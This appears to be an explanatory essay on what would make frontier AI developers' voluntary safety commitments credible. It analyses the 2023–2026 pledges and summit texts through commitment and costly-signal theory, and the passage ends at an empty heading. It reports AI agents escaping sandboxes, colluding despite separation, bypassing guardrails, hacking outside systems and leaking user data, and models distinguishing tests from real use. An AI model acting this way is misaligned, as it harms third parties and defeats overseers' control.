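# What a credible safety commitment from frontier AI developers would have to contain

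## Frontier developers and the kinds of safety promise they make

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Since July 2023, these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, hold back a model they cannot make safe. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required the company to make it.

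As of December 2026, there are few frontier developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, names the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, and Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips, signs some of the same pledges. It is unclear exactly which companies belong in the group because the frontier moves. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quote a definition that seven companies accepted in 2023, which describes a frontier model as one "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Taken literally, this definition excluded every model the seven companies were already selling.

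### The risks behind the promises

Most of the promises cover severe risks, such as mass casualties or an attack on essential services, and not everyday faults like wrong answers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research itself. A few companies focus on a different set of risks. Cohere, for instance, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

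The first two dangers are forms of misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm. In biology, the companies fear that a model could let someone with an ordinary science degree do what used to take a specialist. How close models are to this is uncertain. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert review of that name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential, but this is weak evidence about the general-purpose models that frontier developers sell. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that the review also leaves open how much such abilities raise the real-world danger, since making a weapon is hard in practice. The evidence on cyber misuse is firmer. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, have reached the top 5% in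 cybersecurity competitions, according to BISI, and in 2026 some of them broke into real systems.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators intended and they fail to notice or cannot stop it in time. It can happen without a malicious user. Automated AI research is partly a loss-of-control risk, because if models do the work of improving models, progress may be too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

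Theft of a model's weights makes the other risks worse. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The thief can use it without the company's monitoring and can try to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The thief could be an outside hacker or an insider, and in 2023 the seven companies named insiders as a threat.

### Terms that recur in the promises

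An evaluation tests a model for capabilities or tendencies that are relevant to risk. For example, Anthropic ran "uplift trials" on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task related to biological weapons. Evaluations can mislead, partly because models have recently begun to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use.

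To turn a test result into a decision, a company needs a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which new safeguards are required. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, current in late 2025, set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI used two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. A promise to take a named action if a named threshold is reached is called an if-then commitment.

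A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask of it, or securing the weights. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a model refuses almost every request for help with a pathogen, but one cleverly worded request in ten thousand still gets through. The residual risk is the harm that could result from that request. In a voluntary scheme, the company usually decides whether the residual risk is small enough.

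Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, such as when an engineer lets an unreleased model write the company's code. A promise that takes effect only at release leaves out the period before it, when harm can already start. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that when agents under test at OpenAI hacked an outside company in 2026, the testing involved an unreleased model.

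When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card (or model card), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. In one set of experiments, the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that it had designed those experiments so that the model could not solve the task without escaping. Readers need to know this to interpret the percentage correctly.

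External evaluators test a company's model, while external auditors check whether the company follows stated rules, for example by searching its records to see whether it ran the promised tests before the release date. Public statements often don't distinguish between these roles. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside "evaluators" office space, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But their task would include monitoring the company's safety practices, which is an auditor's work.

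### Four kinds of text

News reports tend to call all of these documents "commitments", though some of them commit no company to anything.

A safety framework is a company's own published policy on severe risks. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In it, the company makes commitments to the public, which it can later revise. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, but only nine contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development of a model. None of the twelve comes from a Chinese company. Yet many businesses now use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), most of them Chinese, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. California's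 Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary.

A government's request binds a company only if the company agrees to it. The company then owes the government whatever it agreed to, which can be hard for outsiders to establish. For example, the US government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August 2026, but its parameters were still unclear a month later, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

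Governments sign summit declarations with one another. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a typical example, governments acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and agreed to cooperate on them. Companies are not parties to these declarations, so a company cannot violate one, even if its executives attended the summit.

In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text, usually with a government as host. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each signatory is accountable to the host government and the public for its own conduct. Each has also made its promise in front of its competitors, who may care more than anyone else whether the promise is kept.

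Some documents are harder to classify. The Biden administration sought and announced the commitments of July 2023, but the companies made the promises, so the text counts as a joint pledge. So does the accord of September 2026, which President Trump published and six companies signed. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explain that "super intelligence" there simply means AI.

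The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 fit none of the four kinds. Britain's Ditchley Foundation published them after a meeting that King Charles convened, and people from the big developers contributed. The foundation says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

### The texts by date

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust.
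- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- **October 2023:** The British government asks frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its summit.
- **30 October 2023:** The G7 governments issue a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **1 November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
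- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- **21 May 2024:** Ten countries and the European Union adopt the Seoul Declaration.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **February 2025:** States sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit, without the United States and Britain.
- **July 2025:** The European Union publishes a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI may sign.
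- **February 2026:** States adopt a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **August 2026:** The US government opens its voluntary security review of advanced models.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei commits Anthropic to employee-like access for outside evaluators.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **4 December 2026:** The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

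### The events of summer and autumn 2026

During the summer OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Researchers from two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and they had found a way to communicate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic and was leaving the industry, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for the US government to help pace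 the automation of AI development, and on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Trump answered that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. Two weeks later Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping sandboxes. The number sounds worse than it is, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have hurt anyone. But some had effects outside testing. OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Basu recounts that on 29 September, the day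 the six companies signed the accord, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

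## What makes a promise credible

The executives who signed the White House accord may all have been sincere, but outsiders cannot check that. Even if they were, their companies might not keep their word two years later, when doing so would mean giving up a product launch. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to house sales, inflation and nuclear war.

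It is more useful to define a credible commitment as a promise that outsiders have good reason to expect a company to keep, even when keeping it is costly, than as a promise they believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a credible commitment as a pledge about future conduct that the other side believes. Under that definition, any promise is credible if the audience is gullible enough, and the same promise can be credible to one audience but not another. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that costly signals persuaded them, but legislators with different views on foreign policy found the same signals more or less credible.

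### Binding oneself

In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince her, because any buyer would say it. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so she must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

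The buyer has changed his own incentives, and the other side can see that he has. Schelling finds the same logic in company law, where textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued.

Even someone who means to keep a promise may need such a device, because the best plan when the promise is made may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed this for government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, and it does.

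In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, the government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, while citizens choose x₁ now and x₂ later. Because x₁ depends on what citizens expect π₂ to be, the government initially plans π₂ partly for its effect on x₁. By the second period x₁ can no longer change, so that reason is gone and a different policy looks best. Citizens who foresee the switch choose a different x₁ from the beginning. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when the government is not shortsighted and weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

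A frontier developer can make a promise in good faith and later have reason to break it. Suppose it promises to hold back any model that crosses a capability threshold. Because of the promise, legislators put off a law, and engineers who worry about safety take jobs there. Then a model crosses the threshold. The company already has the benefits of the promise and has already paid for the training, so releasing the model may now seem best, even to the people who wrote the promise.

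### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a party would be unwilling to take if it lacked the intention it claims. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a state's leaders to send one. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, for instance because their own voters would punish them. Or they can sink costs by accepting a loss now, whatever happens later. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders sometimes do bluff, which Fearon says he cannot fully explain.

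Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that Fearon's analysis separated commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. The distinction matters for AI. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected partners. If Anthropic gave up revenue to do this, it sank a cost, and outsiders learned something about its priorities at the time. But the decision did not increase what Anthropic would lose by releasing the next such model. Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs can reassure anyone when the later prize is very large, because a party with bad intentions has the most to gain from winning trust and will gladly bear the cost.

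*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals into four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI. The last column gives one of the report's examples for each.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
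|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover them by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

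CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, that definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would punish it for skipping the tests. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

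The evidence that such signals work is mixed. In Quek's experiments, most kinds of low-cost signal were no more credible than free ones, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, however, helped even when they were low. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates a model of international disputes in which raising a country's cost of backing down makes it stand firm more often in 78% of pairings of one country against another. But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War history that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, outsiders should expect most promises to include a way out, and the update clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks fit that pattern.

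*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood outsiders can judge from evidence and arguments. It draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technical checks around an aircraft maker rather than on the maker's publicity about safety. The paper acknowledges that aircraft still crash, that some important claims about AI cannot be verified, and that verification alone is not enough, because someone must still give developers a reason to behave well.

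### Sincerity, ambition and legal force

A promise can have other virtues, such as sincerity, without being credible. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would happily promise never to identify him. The prisoner may mean it, but both know that once he is free he will have no reason to stay silent, so the promise is useless to them.

A promise can be ambitious without being precise. A government that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible" has promised a great deal, but nobody can measure whether it has kept that promise. If it promised a 5% rise by a fixed date, it would be promising less but giving its partners more to rely on.

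Legal force does not guarantee credibility either. A building contractor with no assets can sign a valid contract. If he abandons the job, the customer can sue and win but will collect nothing.

### A condition for keeping a promise

Schelling's bet works because the buyer is certain to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and because that forfeit is larger than the $4,000 he would gain by buying the house for $16,000. If the third party had only an even chance of learning the sale price, the expected forfeit would fall to $2,500, and the seller could hold out for up to $17,500.

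The same reasoning gives a simple condition for companies. Let G be the company's gain from breaking its promise, p the chance that someone detects the breach and proves it, F the legal penalty, and R the loss of custom and reputation. A company that cares only about its own profit keeps the promise if

p(F + R) ≥ G

Suppose a developer could make an extra $200 million by skipping some promised tests and releasing its model early. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, p is 0.1, and F and R must total at least $2 billion to make running the tests the better choice. If p is 0.9, about $222 million is enough. A good auditor who raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 can therefore deter skipping the tests as much as a ninefold increase in penalties would. If the largest possible fine were $10 million, customers and investors would have to inflict the other $212 million in losses even at p = 0.9.

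G covers more than sales, because a company can also suffer for keeping its word. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a supplier's government business, in a dispute over how the department could use the company's AI. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A company that fears such treatment has more to gain from breaking its promise than the sales it forecasts.

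Among other things, the model leaves out that some executives would keep a promise at a loss because they think it right or believe the danger is real. Their willingness makes the promise safer than the condition implies, but outsiders can't measure it, and it may disappear when those executives leave or their aims change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem when it happens to states.

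Fear of an accident also makes a promise more credible. If skipping the tests carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, which reduces the gain from skipping them from $200 million to $100 million. But the company counts only its own losses, and most of the harm from a severe accident would fall on other people, which is why those people wanted a promise.

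Finally, nobody knows G in advance. Patell and Guest worry that powerful AI could make its owner so rich or dominant that penalties which look enormous today become trivial. They call this the "power shift" problem. They are writing about states, but the problem applies to companies too. If G in the example grew to $2 billion, the losses would have to exceed $2.2 billion even at p = 0.9. Whoever designs a penalty should therefore base it on the largest plausible gain over the life of the promise.

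### Six tests

A promise can fail this condition in several ways, and each suggests a test. A credible promise should be definite, observable, checked by someone independent, hard to withdraw and possible to keep, and breaking it should leave the developer worse off.

If people can't agree on what would count as a breach, nobody can prove one, and p stays near zero however large the penalties are. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others, but had not fixed the base amounts. Nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so the threat was not convincing. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards has the same problem. Vague wording also makes it easier for the company to decide later, perhaps in good faith, that the promise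 never covered the case at hand.

A definite promise may still concern something outsiders can't see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the voter voted, so Schelling suggests he may have to make payment depend on his candidate winning. The parties base the deal on something they can observe, even if they care about something else. Similarly, a promise to be careful with an unreleased model is worth less to outsiders than a promise to log every use of it and hand over the logs. This is only a partial fix, because a company can keep perfect logs and still be careless.

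Someone then has to judge the evidence, and a company that judges itself has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues recommend third-party audits over self-assessment. But third parties can be influenced too. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the other party to the bet to release the buyer. An auditor that the company chooses, pays and can dismiss is open to similar pressure. The best auditor would be one whose whole business depends on never giving in to such pressure.

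Detection achieves little if the company faces no penalty for breaking its promise. Damage to its reputation may be a weak penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the breach helped the United States, and customers may likewise forgive a company that broke a safety promise to give them a better model sooner. Alternatively, the company could put down a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest suggest a similar arrangement for states, though they admit it would be largely unprecedented. In the example above, with p at 0.9, a deposit of $225 million would be enough even if no customer left.

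Even a large penalty is useless if the company can rewrite its promise just before releasing a model that would have broken it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which reviews several systems of AI governance, rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on four of six dimensions and notes that the companies revise them unilaterally. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure to do so. AI companies have a better reason than instructors to want flexibility, because knowledge of the risks changes quickly and a threshold set today may turn out to be wrong. A promise therefore need not be permanent to be credible, but it needs a procedure that makes withdrawal slow and public, and preferably gives someone outside the company a say.

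Penalties affect only what a company can choose. According to Patell and Guest, making AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of request is an unsolved technical problem. A developer that promises its model will never help anyone build a weapon is promising something it can't control. But it can promise to run a particular test, or to withdraw a model within a day of discovering a serious failure. To keep even these promises, it needs the staff and technical means ready beforehand.

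### Two hard cases

The six tests measure how far outsiders can rely on a promise, but outsiders have to judge separately whether the promise is worth having. For example, a developer could promise to publish a system card within 24 hours of every release and to pay $1 million each time the card is late, under a contract that it can't change without a year's notice. Journalists could easily check whether it met the deadline, and the promise would pass all six tests. It would still be nearly worthless if the developer could put whatever it liked in the card.

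A perfect record of keeping a small promise is weak evidence that a developer would keep larger ones. Schelling thinks small bargains can build trust. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, both may hold back for fear of being cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks much. But this works because every step stays small. A company that has always published its system cards on time has not shown what it would do with $200 million at stake.

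If a company promises only that it will not release a model it believes to be dangerous, the promise fails most of the tests, even if the company's leaders are completely sincere. Nobody outside can see what the leaders believe, an auditor has nothing definite to check, and the leaders can change their minds without breaking their word. The promise might still hold for years, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that a company may well act on such a belief. But anyone who relies on the promise is relying on those particular people and their judgment under commercial pressure.

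A sincere company could make its promise much stronger by agreeing to a definite threshold and a heavy penalty for ignoring it. If it never intends to release a dangerous model, it should not much mind these terms, whereas a company that wanted to keep its options open would have more to lose from them. Refusing them is therefore some evidence of insincerity, but not strong evidence, because an honest company may also worry that the threshold is in the wrong place or that an auditor will wrongly accuse it of a breach.

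## What governments and summits have asked for, and what stricter critics wanted

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models, but they did not promise any particular response if a test went badly. Ten months later, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. So the official texts became more demanding, at least for a while. But no company accepted a penalty in any of the texts below, and most clauses about outside scrutiny let the company decide how much to allow.

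| Text | Who made the promise | Deadline | Words that weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies | None | "work toward", "invest in", "prioritize" |
| British request for policies, autumn 2023 | Nobody, though seven companies answered | Before the November summit | The recommended practices are only a "point of reference" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Twenty-eight countries and the EU | None for companies | "encourage", "context-appropriate" |
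| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025 | "as appropriate", "if at all", "may evolve" |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Unclear | None | "common sense", "can and should" |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in July 2023:

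1. Have people inside and outside the company red-team new models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell whether AI made a recording or an image.
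6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what people should and shouldn't use them for.
7. Prioritise research on the risks that AI poses to society.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The commitments to red-teaming, labelling and public reports are the most definite. An outsider could probably catch a company that skipped one of them altogether, though the company still chooses how hard to test and how much to report. A promise to "invest in" security is weaker, because a company keeps it whether it spends a million dollars or a billion. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is weaker still, because a company can do that for years without sharing any. The eighth commitment is hardly about safety, since a company could keep it by selling a good medical model.

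None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model. The companies also set no dates, although they said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The British request and the Bletchley Declaration

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park, and they did so on 27 October. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists replies from the same seven companies that had made the White House commitments.

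Donelan asked about nine areas, six of which overlap with the White House list: testing and red-teaming, reporting and information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, and research on risks. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and what the government called "responsible capability scaling". This last area involves an if-then commitment, and the White House list had nothing like it. A company would state in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will tell if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause.

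On the same day, the government published 42 practices that a good policy might include. The accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, says in its closing notes that nobody had to adopt them. Donelan had asked the companies only to outline their policies, so a company without a policy could comply by saying so. When Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the replies, they found that Google DeepMind had answered the question on capability scaling by saying it was still preparing its approach, and Microsoft had referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing.

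Five days later, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that the developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. But they only encouraged those developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, so a company could publish nothing and argue that this was appropriate in its context.

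### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

The promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) go much further. The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. They reaffirmed the eight White House commitments almost word for word and then accepted eight numbered paragraphs:

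- **I.** Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
- **III.** Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- **IV.** Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below.
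- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.
- **VI.** Give named roles and enough resources to the people responsible.
- **VII.** Report publicly on progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

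The signatories also fixed a flaw in the White House text, which had covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The Seoul definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. But a company whose best model trails the frontier can still sign and have no obligations until it catches up.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in any of these texts. If a company cannot apply safeguards that keep risks below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The word "develop" extends the promise to the period before release.

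The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own safeguards and judges the residual risk. The signatories agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and they accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But they also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that gives novices "significant" help with a dangerous pathogen, and in a trial novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices without it. The company could decide that this increase is not significant, or it could raise the threshold and publish a paragraph explaining why. Either way, it could release the model and claim, with some justification, to have kept its promise.

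The drafting is loosest on the role of outsiders. Companies "will" carry out core duties such as assessing risks and setting thresholds, but for the most part they only "should" listen to outsiders. Three of the text's four uses of "as appropriate" qualify a company's dealings with outsiders: whether it considers the results of external evaluations, whether its home government has a say in the thresholds, and whether trusted bodies get the details it withholds from the public. The fourth concerns assessments before and during training and is easier to defend, since there is little to test before training begins. A company can comply with paragraph VIII by announcing that it involves no outsiders at all.

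The signatories set themselves only one deadline, which was to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris, about nine months later. This is the easiest promise in the text to check, because anyone could see whether a framework had appeared, though a company could meet the deadline with a poor one.

For the companies, the Paris summit mattered mainly as a deadline. The states that signed its statement wrote mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy, and on safety they did little more than note the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. States adopted another declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. Companies were not parties to either document.

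### The Dumfries House Principles

Several companies that signed in Seoul also helped to draft the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which are far vaguer. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper of that name, prints the ten headings. In short, they are:

1. AI drives human progress.
2. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense."
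3. AI has to benefit both people and nature.
4. Those who hold power over AI have duties and should answer to someone.
5. People must stay accountable for the gravest decisions.
6. All of this covers machines such as robots, and not only software.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
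10. AI can and should widen access to education.

Only the second heading is specifically about frontier development, and it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A developer racing its rivals to build the most powerful model could sincerely agree that prudence is common sense.

The five-page text is more specific than its headings. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under the text a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or freedom. *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026), an explainer from a little-known news site that relies partly on Politico, adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. These clauses are definite enough that anyone could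 see the breach if a hospital let a model refuse treatment and gave patients no human to appeal to. But the hospital would have committed that breach, and the developer that sold the model might have had no say in how the hospital used it.

It isn't clear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies "signatories", but Faisal says the document has no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation speaks only of "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other firms. The foundation published the text, so its wording deserves more weight. A company accused of a breach could reply that it had only sent someone to confidential talks. That would be harder for OpenAI to argue than for most, because George Osborne, who runs its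 work with governments, welcomed the principles in the foundation's announcement.

News coverage has also made the principles sound stricter than their headings. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), humans must always be in control of the technology. But the fifth heading covers only accountability "where stakes are ultimate", and a company can be accountable for a system it has failed to control.

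Thesis9 makes the best case for the document, which is that campaigners and journalists can quote it back at the companies. If a company that welcomed the principles later builds a product that manipulates children, its critics can point to the text. The argument seems right for the more specific clauses but is less persuasive for prudence, because every developer already describes itself as prudent.

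Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but said companies cannot go on operating as if they alone decide what happens. He wanted governments to act on the developers' own warnings.

### Soares on the nine areas

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made a harsher version of this complaint three years earlier, just before the Bletchley summit opened. MIRI is a research group that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* contains his verdict on each of the nine areas in Donelan's request. Soares called most of the requests "fine", although he believes that any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk and wants such work halted indefinitely.

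He thought reporting and information sharing were clearly good, channels for reporting vulnerabilities did no harm, and controls on training data were fine but minor. He liked labels for AI-generated material mainly because a government that can trace violations of a labelling rule is closer to knowing who is building AI and whether they take basic precautions, and it may need that knowledge later for something more serious. Monitoring for misuse seemed reasonable to him, but he doubted it would do much to reduce the risk of extinction.

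Soares thought evaluations and red-teaming were at least harmless, but he worried about what would happen after an evaluation found a problem. He thought their main value might be to make it obvious sooner that developers had to stop. On security, he wanted the government to go further and say outright that companies cannot keep publishing model weights indefinitely, because he believed the weights would eventually be dangerous enough to kill everyone. He thought publishing weights and algorithmic ideas was already doing more harm than good, because it brought more groups into the race and made the race harder to slow.

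Soares disliked the wording of two requests. The first, for research to "identify and address" emerging risks, suggested to him that a company would watch its models for bad behaviour, fix whatever it saw and carry on. He would have preferred a request to prioritise technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, because such research might show that the whole current approach has to be abandoned. The second request was for "responsible capability scaling", but Soares said there was then no responsible way to scale up frontier AI. He still thought it good for companies to write down the conditions under which they would pause, but he wanted them to promise by default not to build anything more capable unless they really needed to, and to list the signs of such a need.

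The choice of default matters a great deal when a company's tests are poor or ambiguous. The Seoul commitments would let the company proceed, because it may do so unless it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. Soares's version would not let it proceed on the basis of the same tests.

### What Soares found missing

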